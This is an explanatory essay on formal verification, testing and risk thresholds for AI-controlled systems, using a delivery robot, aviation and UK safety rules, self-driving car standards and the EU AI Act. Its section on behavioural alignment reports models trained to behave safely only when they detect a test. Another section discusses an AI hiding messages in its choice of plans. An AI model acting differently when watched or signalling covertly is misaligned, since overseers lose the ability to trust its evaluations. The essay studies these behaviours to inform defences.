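Suppose the makers watched 10,000 slow crossings and counted five collisions. The best estimate of the risk per crossing is 0.0005, but with so few collisions, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0002 to 0.0012. If the makers give the verifier this range, the proof has to hold for every value in it. At 0.0012, three slow crossings carry a risk of 1 − 0.9988³ = 0.0036, so the plan that passed now fails. Fast crossings are riskier, so the robot stays in the depot.

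The makers could instead average over the range. If every value in it is equally likely, the average risk per slow crossing is 0.0007, and three crossings carry a risk of 0.0021, which passes. That is a sensible forecast for one trip but not a guarantee, because all the robots share the same true risk. If that risk is 0.0012 per crossing, a fleet making 1,000 trips a day will have about 3.6 collisions a day for as long as it runs.

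More data would narrow the range. With ten collisions in 20,000 crossings, the upper end falls to about 0.0009, and three slow crossings pass at 0.0028.

The same idea works for larger models. As Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain, a robust Markov decision process replaces each exact probability distribution with a set of possible ones. An imaginary opponent called "nature" then picks the worst distribution in the set. For the highest probability of reaching a bad state, the equation becomes

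v(s) = the maximum, over actions a and over distributions P in the set for s and a, of Σ P(s′) × v(s′).

The simplest version gives each probability a lower and an upper limit. The probabilities of the bad outcomes can't all be at their upper limits, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. In a more detailed model, for example, the robot might also stall in the road, where a car later hits it with probability 0.1.

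| Outcome of a crossing | Lower limit | Upper limit | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.0002 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| Stall | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0088 |
| Safely across | 0.99 | 0.9988 | 0.99 |

To find the worst case, the verifier first assigns every outcome its lower limit, and these limits add up to 0.9912. It then assigns the remaining 0.0088, starting with the worst outcome. Collisions receive 0.001, which brings them to their upper limit, and stalls receive the other 0.0078. The worst-case collision probability is therefore 0.0012 + 0.0088 × 0.1 = 0.00208.

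This calculation is fast if the risks for each state and action can vary separately. The result is then also the same whether a risk stays fixed or changes within its range each time the robot returns to the same kerb. But treating the risks as separate can be too pessimistic. Suppose lorries from a building site use either the first road or the second, so that each road's risk lies between 0.0002 and 0.0012 but the two always add up to 0.0014. If the third road's risk is 0.001, the true worst case for the trip is about 0.0024. A verifier that ignores the link gets 0.0034 and rejects the plan. Keeping such links in the model makes the general problem NP-hard.

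The makers could instead list a few complete models, one for each road the lorries might be on, and require a plan to meet the limit in all of them. The best plan may then depend on what has happened so far, because early crossings give the robot clues about which model is right. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) applies the worst-case approach to models in which several players act at once.

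None of this helps with the frozen water main, because the usual methods assume that a step with zero probability in one possible model has zero probability in all of them. Wider ranges therefore allow for more collisions of the kinds the makers thought of, but not for new kinds.

### An allowance for a wrong model

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound that allows for omissions from the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ. The proof applies as long as the model is right at every step. The probability that it is right is at least 1 − e for the first step, at least (1 − e)² for the first two, and so on. This assumes that e limits the probability of error at each step whatever happened before. Without that assumption, the bound is 1 − n × e, which is almost the same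 when n × e is small.

For e = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, the bound is about 0.905. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds, and after an hour the bound has fallen to 0.027. The robot may still be safe, since most modelling errors do no harm, but the proof is no longer much evidence that it is.

One way to define how wrong a probabilistic model may be is to say that its probability for any event at the next step differs from the true one by at most e. Over n steps, the true collision probability is then at most the model's figure plus 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. If each crossing is one step and e is 0.0001, this adds about 0.0003 to the upper bound on the risk of a three-crossing trip. In the original model, three slow crossings still pass, at 0.0018, but the plan with one fast crossing rises from 0.002998 to 0.0033 and fails.

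The error bound e covers a burst water main, since that is one more way for the model to be wrong, but only if somebody can justify the value of e. For a braking system, engineers can measure the largest error in their model. For drivers and pedestrians, the figure has to come from expert judgement or observation. Records of past trips may also give too low a figure, because a search for plans that look safe favours those on which the model is too optimistic, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

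### What testing can add

If a failure has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 3/n. For the robot's 1,000 trips without a collision, this limit is 0.003.

Under this rule, supporting e = 0.0001 takes about 30,000 steps with no mismatch between the model and the world. For the bound over 1,000 steps to reach 0.997, e has to be about 0.000003, which takes a million such steps.

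Real trips include events that nobody thought to put in a model. If water mains burst often enough to matter, some of the test trips will run into one. But the formula assumes the trips are independent, and 1,000 trips along the same three roads in one dry week provide much less information than 1,000 independent trips would.

Conformal prediction is a related method for systems that make predictions. Suppose a neural network predicts where a pedestrian will be one second from now. The makers record 99 pedestrians, measure how far off each prediction was, and sort the errors by size. The 95th smallest is, say, 0.8 metres. If the next pedestrian is like the others, the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being at most 0.8 metres. The verifier can then require the robot to avoid the whole circle within 0.8 metres of the predicted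 point.

The guarantee holds for any network, however bad, although a bad one produces circles so large that the robot can hardly move. A 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999 recordings. The guarantee is only an average. If one pedestrian in ten is a child, the circles could contain 99% of adults but only 60% of children and still reach 95% overall.

Both methods depend on the future resembling the past. Suppose the robot has made 3,000 trips without a collision, which gives a bound of 0.001. Next year, 1% of trips encounter conditions that never occurred in the tests, such as floods. The tests give no information about those trips, so the collision probability could be as high as 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011, almost four times the limit. The same change lowers the pedestrian guarantee only from 95% to about 94%. A small change in conditions can ruin a bound on a rare event, and safety limits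 usually concern rare events. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should assume that conditions will change, partly because powerful AI systems will create new situations.

Failures in different parts of a system may also not be independent. If a camera and a laser sensor each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. But suppose all the misses happen in fog, which is present 1% of the time and makes each sensor miss one pedestrian in ten. Each sensor still misses one in 1,000 overall, but now both miss the same pedestrian one time in 10,000. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal the difference.

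| Method | Chance | Uncertain numbers | Omitted events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | Yes | No | No |
| Ranges or sets of distributions | Yes | Yes, if they contain the truth | No |
| Several complete models | Yes | Yes, if one of them is right | Only events that one of them includes |
| Choices left open | Yes, without using probabilities | Yes, for those choices | Only choices that the model lists |
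| Allowance e for model error | Yes | Yes, if e is large enough | Yes, if e is large enough |
| Tests and conformal prediction | Yes | Yes, at a stated confidence | Yes, while conditions stay the same |
| Runtime monitor with a backup | No | Only slowly, as data build up | If the sensors notice in time and the backup still works |

### A test that the system can recognise

Testing eventually ends, so at least one change in conditions is certain. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies systems that can detect clues about whether they are being tested. "Normative indistinguishability" means that two systems follow different norms but produce the same results under a given set of tests.

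The main theorem assumes that the tests cover finitely many situations, that a system's behaviour may depend on clues that tend to accompany testing, and that there are two possible systems that behave alike in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. Each possible test record is then as likely from one system as from the other, so no way of scoring the records can distinguish the two systems, even if the same tests are repeated. The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, so the interesting question is whether such pairs of systems are realistic.

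In one of Santos-Grueiro's two examples, an agent has to get past lava in a simulated grid. Blue guardrails line a bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half of the layouts used afterwards. One agent is always careful, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs each, their failure rates in testing were 0.009% and 0.008%. Afterwards they were 0.024% and 48.4%. From the test runs alone, a statistician would have put the second agent's failure rate below about 0.016%, which is roughly 3,000 times too low.

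In the other example, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 1,500 training examples to answer with a "refuse" label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when they announced real use. On new requests it did this every time. When the announcements were reworded, it gave the intended label in only 15.9% of cases and neither label in two thirds of cases. The model had apparently learned to react to particular words rather than to the idea of being tested. This shows that a modest amount of ordinary training can produce such a switch deliberately, but not how often one appears by accident.

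A more encouraging result is that the probability of any action can differ between testing and real use by at most √(2I), where I measures how much the system's observations reveal about which of the two is going on. If testers make the two situations look identical, I is zero and the system behaves the same way in both. But for this bound to fall below 0.01, which is still more than three times the robot's limit, I has to be so small that even the best possible guesser could tell a test from real use only 50.5% of the time.

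Santos-Grueiro concludes that evaluators also need to look inside a model, but does not claim that present tools are good enough for a guarantee. With a shield, nobody has to infer from past tests what the system will do next.

### Can anyone prove something about the physical world?

Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, wanted harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics", even with a superintelligent opponent. Andrew Dickson responded to claims of this kind in a 2024 essay, arguing that strong guarantees about the physical world would not arrive in the near term. His objection is that proofs are about symbols, so a proof about a machine in the world is about a simplified description of it. For example, the software that helped to land the Perseverance rover on Mars came with a formal guarantee, but this covered only bugs in the code, not the landing or even a faulty transistor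 in the lander's computer. The objection does not depend on undecidability, which engineers can often avoid by designing a system with a proof in mind.

Dickson added several further arguments:

- The most serious threats from AI involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model precisely. Showing that a new virus is harmless would take a simulation of an entire body.
- Even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail.
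- AI will help to find proofs, but the harder work lies in the models and specifications.
- A customer can't easily tell whether the machine on the bench is the one that the proof describes.

Nora Ammann, who later took over ARIA's programme, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann accepts that guarantees concern a model, but argues that the model can be imprecise as long as it is a "sound overapproximation", meaning that it allows everything that can really happen, and perhaps more. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. The model doesn't need exact starting conditions either. The proof that the robot stops before the kerb requires brakes at least as good as stated, but doesn't require the position of every wet leaf.

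A cautious model does not have to be precise, but a very cautious one may not allow any useful proof. When the robot's model let every driver be distracted, no plan passed. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, made a similar objection in a comment on Ammann's essay. Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that approximations could be both sound and informative, described the programme as "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Hatfield-Dodds also complained that advocates call for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when they argue that the work is important, but limit those guarantees to well-understood closed fields when they argue that it is feasible.

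DNA synthesis shows how much a guarantee depends on which property people choose to prove. Ammann suggests comparing each protein a virus encodes with every protein on the surface of a human cell, to check whether any could help the virus enter. If none could, the virus can't infect people, and the check doesn't require simulating a human body. It would also reject some useful gene therapies. Because it relies on predictions about how proteins interact, it needs its own allowance for error. It also wouldn't catch a toxin that does harm without infecting anyone.

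In another comment, Steve Omohundro, Tegmark's co-author on *Provably safe systems*, proposed a simpler approach in which the machine would print only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Proving that it obeys the list takes almost no biology, because the board judges which sequences are safe. This seems a good answer to Dickson, but it gives up the claim that the proof itself rules out harm. It also leaves open whether the machine matches its description. Ammann would use cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware, but somebody still has to check that the hardware is genuine.

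Dickson's essay also contrasted proofs with mere estimates of failure rates. Ammann rightly answers that this is a false choice, since a proof can establish that a probability is at most 1%. Such a bound is less useful against an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is 63%.

One complaint is that guarantees would hold only for short periods. Ammann replies that short periods can be enough if a backup controller is ready to take over. But shorter proofs don't stop modelling errors from adding up. A hundred proofs of ten steps each give the same 0.905 as one proof of 1,000 steps. The benefit comes from a monitor that detects when events depart from the model while the backup can still help. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but thinks it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee.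 That seems mistaken, because the guarantee depends on the model, and the monitor checks the model.

Effects on people's minds are harder to monitor. An AI system that proposes plans could hide a message in its choice among them. Four of the robot's eight plans met the original limit, so choosing among those four could carry two bits per trip. Ammann suggests asking for a proof that the proposed solution is the only one that meets the specification. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit, unless it also signals in another way, such as through the time it takes to reply. This could work for a scheduling problem, but hardly for a conversation. Ammann concedes that the whole approach is unpromising for chatbots, and recommends it for fields with solid science behind them, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

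Dalrymple and colleagues reply to sceptics more generally that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least puts them in writing. That is a fair point. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, people can build sufficiently accurate models. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, whereas a safety model has to cover every plan in advance.

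AI progress since then has settled part of the dispute. In a second talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI systems' success rate at proving existing programs correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When they had to write both the program and the proof, they succeeded 82% of the time in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The proofs about Signal and the open-source libraries followed in 2026, so Hatfield-Dodds now has a demonstration for software. Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs but counted modelling software among the hard parts, and AI agents have since become good at that too.

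Tegmark's proposal has moved in the same direction. In the 2025 talk, he proposes having powerful neural networks discover new algorithms and write them out as verified programs, which people would deploy instead of the networks. If this worked for the delivery robot, a readable program would steer it and would be far easier to check than a neural network, but the robot's makers would still need to know how drivers behave.

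Dickson's argument still holds on that point, because faster provers don't speed up the collection of evidence. A fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day completes 20,000 crossings in a week, enough to bring the upper end of the range down to 0.0009 if the collision rate stays at 0.0005. But the result applies to that week's weather and traffic, and collecting evidence about winter conditions would take a whole winter. The robots would also have to make those crossings before anyone had shown that they met the limit.

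## How do established safety industries decide how much risk is acceptable?

Somebody has to choose the limit on the delivery robot's collision risk. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear power stations and chemical plants have set such limits for decades and published how they did it. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems at least as safety-critical as these technologies should meet standards at least as strict, so it matters how those standards were chosen.

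### One in a billion per flight hour

Under American rules, any failure that would cause a catastrophe in a large aircraft must be "extremely improbable". Engineers who put a number on this use about one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, traces the number to British work on Concorde in the 1960s and the British rules that followed:

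1. The British regulator put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours.
2. It roughly estimated that 10% of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems. Such accidents should therefore happen less than once in 10 million hours.
3. Adding up the probabilities of every possible catastrophic failure proved impractical. The regulator assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 of them and gave each an equal share, which is one in a billion.

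The figure of 100 possible failures was a convenient assumption. If the regulator had assumed 1,000, the limit would have been one in ten billion. The calculation also contains a value judgement, because it sets the highest acceptable rate of such accidents at the existing rate.

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and later aligned it with Europe's. Less severe failures may happen more often.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
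|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries among passengers | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

"Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the failure to happen in the whole life of all aircraft of one type. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours. A failure exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of ever happening. But if each aircraft had 100 possible failures, all at the limit, the fleet could expect nine catastrophes. The FAA says the figures are not its goals for accident rates.

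Meeting the number is not enough either. If experience shows that a failure can happen, regulators won't dismiss it just because a calculation puts its probability below one in a billion. With narrow exceptions, the rules also forbid designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed under these combined rules have proved acceptably safe in service. Regulators chose the numbers without giving passengers a direct say, but decades of flying have since tested the result.

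### Why test flights cannot show it

Under the 3/n rule, testers would need about three billion flight hours without a failure to support a limit of one failure per billion flight hours with 95% confidence. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 300 years to log that many hours.

Engineers instead test the parts and calculate how likely the whole system is to fail. Suppose an aircraft crashes only if two pumps both fail, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight. Testers can support that figure by running pumps on the ground for a total of 300,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail on one flight in 10 billion, which is well within the limit. But pumps can fail together, as a camera and a laser sensor can in fog, so the FAA expects manufacturers to look for shared causes, such as fires, leaking fluid and maintenance mistakes.

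This method suits pumps better than software, where a mistake in the design is present in every copy from the start. For complex electronic systems, manufacturers must also show that their development process was likely to catch errors in the requirements, design and code.

### Tolerable is not the same as acceptable

Until the mid-1980s, people in Britain tended to leave decisions about tolerable risk to experts. In his 1986 report on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station, Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He argued that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk.

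In response, HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). It invited public comment and revised the document in 1992, after a second inquiry had examined it. The revised text states that final judgements about tolerable risk are "not matters for experts alone" but for the people who bear the risks. People find a risk acceptable if they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. They tolerate a risk if they live with it to gain some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and expect it to be reduced further where possible.

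HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) applies the idea to hazards in general. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both groups. Risks in between are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable.

The workers' limit came from existing practice, and according to the consultancy Risktec, it was close to the risk that people already ran in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing. HSE judged that the limit should be ten times stricter for people who have a risk imposed on them for the benefit of society. Most industries are far safer than these limits require, so neither matters much in practice. For example, about 1 construction worker in 21,000 died at work in 1999/2000.

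The duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable has more effect. A company must weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents, and take the precaution unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

A delivery robot fleet can meet a fixed collision limit and still expose some people to unacceptable risk. A fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day just inside the limit of 0.003 per trip has about 1,100 collisions a year. Suppose one collision in 1,000 is fatal, so about 1.1 people die each year. If 20,000 people use these roads and share the risk equally, each has a yearly risk of about 1 in 18,000, which is in the tolerable range. But if 2,000 of them, perhaps older people who cross slowly, bear half the risk, each of those 2,000 has a yearly risk of about 1 in 3,700, which is unacceptable.

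Even if everyone shared the risk equally, meeting the limit wouldn't be enough. Making all three crossings slowly, instead of one fast and two slow, would halve the collisions and save about 0.55 lives a year. It would add a minute to each trip, or about 6,100 hours a year. If an hour of delay costs £20 and society values preventing a death at £2 million, the delay would cost about £120,000 and the benefit would be worth £1.1 million. The company would have to choose the slow crossings, even though a verifier had proved that the faster plan met the limit. To check this duty, a verifier would have to compare the plan with every practicable alternative, and somebody would have to put a price on time and on lives.

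HSE calls its numbers guidelines, and public concern can override them. In 1993, four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay. Deaths in such activities were rare, and the authorities normally reserved licensing for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. Ministers still asked for a consultation on licensing these activities. The public supported licensing, and the rules took effect in 1996.

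### How to read a societal risk curve

A limit on each person's risk doesn't distinguish between 100 accidents that kill one person each and one accident that kills 100. People often react more strongly to the single large accident. A societal risk curve addresses this by setting the highest tolerable frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people, with F falling as N rises.

HSE gives one point on such a curve. An accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit came from studies of the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable.

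Someone has to decide how steeply the curve falls before it can be drawn from one point. Suppose F is inversely proportional to N, with F = 0.01 / N. Suppose also that a chemical site has three possible accidents, which would kill 10, 50 and 200 people, with yearly probabilities of 0.0004, 0.0001 and 0.00008. Because the curve shows the probability of N *or more* deaths, each row of the table adds the probabilities of all accidents at least that large.

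| Deaths | Site's yearly frequency | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 0.0004 + 0.0001 + 0.00008 = 0.00058 | 0.001 | yes |
| 50 or more | 0.0001 + 0.00008 = 0.00018 | 0.0002 | yes |
| 200 or more | 0.00008 | 0.00005 | no |

The site meets HSE's criterion for 50 deaths but exceeds the extended curve's limit for 200. The owners would have to make the largest accident less likely, even though it is already the rarest of the three.

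A steeper curve reflects a stronger aversion to large disasters. If F fell with the square of N, the limit for 200 deaths would be 0.0000125, four times stricter. Either curve is easy to write as a formal specification, with one inequality for each N, but choosing between them is a value judgement. HSE also warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit very different risks, such as a dam burst or a stadium crush.

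### "Keep a safe distance" as a formula

Self-driving cars raise these questions for AI. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from an estimate that human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours. It assumes that society will want machines to be 1,000 times safer, which gives a limit of one fatal accident per billion hours. The figure was partly inspired by aviation, but aviation applies the one-in-a-billion hourly limit to each of 100 possible failures, while the paper applies it to all fatal accidents together.

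Demonstrating such a rate by driving would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. The three researchers, who worked at the car-technology company Mobileye, therefore proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that a car can provably follow. The rules, which interpret the legal duty to take reasonable care, are meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash. It could still be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop others from hitting it.

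One rule is not to hit the car in front. In the worst case considered, the front car brakes hard, and the rear car speeds up until it responds and then brakes only moderately. The smallest safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a while it responds, then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B.

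Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake within its response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the one in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later formally verified the rules for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars travelling towards each other.

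The proof holds for a wide range of values of B, so it can't show which one is right. The figures in the table are for a lane full of 4.6-metre cars, all keeping the minimum distance, with the other values held fixed.

| Hardest braking to allow for, B | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | 1,960 |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,600 |
| 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 1,440 |
| No limit (the front car could stop dead) | 65.4 m | 1,030 |

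Engineers can measure the car's response time and limit its acceleration. The minimum braking expected of the car, b, depends partly on physics, such as its brakes and wet roads. It is also partly a value judgement, because harder braking allows shorter gaps but is worse for passengers and for anyone following closely. The maximum braking assumed of the car in front, B, is mostly a value judgement about which behaviour a driver should have to allow for. If the rule assumes 8 m/s² and somebody brakes at 10 m/s² to avoid a child, the car behind may hit them even though it followed the rule. Assuming the hardest possible braking would require longer gaps, so fewer people could use the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set these values.

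### Careful and competent drivers

By contrast, the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out who decides and what they should aim for, but gives no formula. The transport secretary may authorise a self-driving vehicle if it can travel "safely and legally", where "safely" means to "an acceptably safe standard".

A statement of safety principles is due to fill in the details. It must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer overall. The transport secretary must consult businesses, road users and road-safety groups on it. Both Houses of Parliament must then approve it before the secretary can authorise any vehicle under this scheme. Elected politicians therefore have a formal role that they didn't have in setting the one-in-a-billion limit.

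The government published a draft with ten principles in June 2026. They include obeying traffic law, responding to hazards early and avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains why the draft requires a standard equivalent to that of careful and competent drivers rather than a higher one. Nobody had defined a higher standard that officials could measure, and going beyond draft international rules could delay vehicles that might save lives. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had thought the standard too low. Others pointed out that it is already higher than average driving, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

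Members of the public who discussed the standard in six workshops moderately supported it, and supported it more strongly once they understood that it was above average. They also found it somewhat ambiguous.

The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it because too few self-driving vehicles operate in Britain to show whether they meet one, and because collision rates vary between types of road. These are reasonable objections to a target that officials would have to check before authorising a vehicle. But an engineer who wants to prove that a car keeps a safe distance still needs a value for B, and the draft principles don't include one.

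The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the principles still need Parliament's approval. In 2025 the government aimed to have the detailed regulations for self-driving vehicles in place by the second half of 2027, according to its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

A separate permit scheme for driverless taxis and buses is moving faster. Ministers put its regulations before Parliament in April 2026 (*Automated Passenger Services Permitting Scheme*). For London, the government grants the permits but needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that the city should grant the permits itself. The committee also doubts that safety records from American cities will apply to London's streets. The national government had cited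 Waymo's record of 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles.

### Does the comparison hold for general-purpose AI?

The comparison with established safety industries holds fairly well for a delivery robot or a driverless taxi. Collisions are easy to count, the people at risk are those on or near certain roads, and regulators can compare the machines with human drivers. A general-purpose AI model, which people use for anything from homework to running a company's computers, differs in several ways.

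Aviation regulators could start from how often aircraft had crashed when setting a limit, but there is no comparable record of catastrophes caused by general-purpose AI. Aircraft designs also stay in service for decades, and manufacturers have to reassess safety when they modify one. AI developers often replace a model within months, and users keep finding new tasks for it, so experience with one version may reveal little about the next.

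AI failures may also spread differently from mechanical ones. A worn pump on one aircraft doesn't wear out the pumps on others, but a million copies of an AI model can all make the same mistake on the same day. Attackers can also cause failures deliberately. The FAA intends its probabilities only for hazards that engineers can control statistically, and an attacker who keeps trying until something works hardly fits that description.

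The unit of exposure is unclear for AI. One catastrophe in a billion flight hours is rare, but a chatbot that caused serious harm in one conversation in a billion would do so about twice a day with two billion conversations daily.

The people at risk from AI are also harder to identify. HSE can calculate the risk to a person who lives beside a chemical plant. An AI model that helped somebody make a biological weapon could harm people who had never used the model, in countries whose governments had no part in approving it.

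HSE's limits differ widely when extended to the worst case. Suppose an AI system could cause only one kind of accident, which would kill all eight billion people. The limit for members of the public would allow a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, because each person's risk of death would equal the probability of the accident. The curve F = 0.01 / N would allow about 1 in 800 billion, which is 80 million times lower, and no test could come close to demonstrating it. HSE never meant its criteria for such a case, so a society that wanted a limit on it would have to choose a new one.

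Aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe is easier to apply to AI, because it doesn't require accident statistics. A company that relied on one filter to stop its AI model from explaining how to make a biological weapon would break the rule. A second filter would help only if the same trick couldn't defeat both.

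## Who sets the criteria for AI systems today?

No authority has given AI developers a numerical limit on risk like aviation's one in a billion. Lawmakers in Europe and California instead require developers of the most capable models to decide for themselves which risks are too high and put their decisions in writing. Other parties can narrow or override these decisions, but their powers differ a lot.

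| Who decides | What they fix | How precise it is | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Danger thresholds, safeguards and whether to release a model | Mostly descriptions in words, with a few numbers | In the EU, the European Commission; in California, no official can reject a threshold as too lax |
| Customer | What the system may do in the customer's own business | Often an exact amount or rule | The developer, through its usage policy, and regulators |
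| Standards body | The steps a company takes to assess and reduce risk | Detailed about the steps, rarely about the acceptable level | The Commission, which decides whether a European standard has legal effect |
| Regulator | Whether a particular company has done enough | Case by case | The courts |
| Legislature | Which systems and harms the law covers, and who must assess them | Sometimes exact about harms, but not about their acceptable probability | A later legislature, or a constitutional court |

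The customer here is a company that deploys a model, such as an airline with an AI booking agent. Its rules, like those that SOTERIA and NOMOS enforced, are the most exact criteria in the table and concern the smallest risks.

### "Judged to be acceptable"

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if companies or public bodies use them in fields such as hiring, education, credit and policing, or build them into products such as medical devices. The provider of such a system, usually the company that developed it, must identify and reduce its risks. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must continue until the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable".

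Article 9 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify who judges whether a system's remaining risk is acceptable. In practice the provider does, since it runs the whole risk management process. For most stand-alone systems, the provider also certifies its own compliance without an outside assessor.

The rule on testing is more precise. Providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The delivery robot's limit of 0.003 is such a threshold, but the Act lets the provider choose the number. If the robot counted as high-risk, its provider could set the limit at 0.003 or 0.005, test against it, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. The provider would have to consider whether the robot was likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, but Article 9 doesn't require it to consult anyone who uses the roads.

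National authorities can disagree with the provider and order it to fix, withdraw or recall a system. Article 82 extends this power to systems that comply with the Act but still endanger people. Public officials therefore make the final decision, though normally only after the system is on the market and somebody has noticed a problem.

*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the test in the Commission's draft unworkable. It recommended adding reasonableness and a comparison of costs and benefits, along with guidance from regulators and a bigger role for the people affected. The final text is somewhat more workable because it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information, and requires reductions only as far as technically feasible. But Article 9 gives providers little help in deciding when the remaining risk is low enough. It contains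 nothing like the British rule that a company may stop when the cost of a precaution is grossly out of proportion to its benefit.

### What the standards can settle

Technical standards are supposed to supply some of the missing detail. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two organisations made up of national standards bodies, to write them. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* argues that the safeguards will also need further official guidance to keep up with the technology.

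Risk management standards usually don't set a limit on acceptable risk, though they could. ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the level. The AI standards will probably work similarly, because no single number could suit both a program that screens job applicants and one that helps to run a power grid. They can still require a company to set its criteria before it sees the test results. This rules out the easiest way to cheat, choosing criteria to fit the results.

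As of December 2026, none of this binds providers yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. The rules for high-risk AI inside other products will apply from 2 August 2028. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to have the standards ready before companies had to comply.

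In the same amendment, the legislature set a limit itself. Since 2 December 2026 the amendment has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent (AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* sets out the dates), and it doesn't let providers judge how much of this is acceptable.

### Europe's code for general-purpose models

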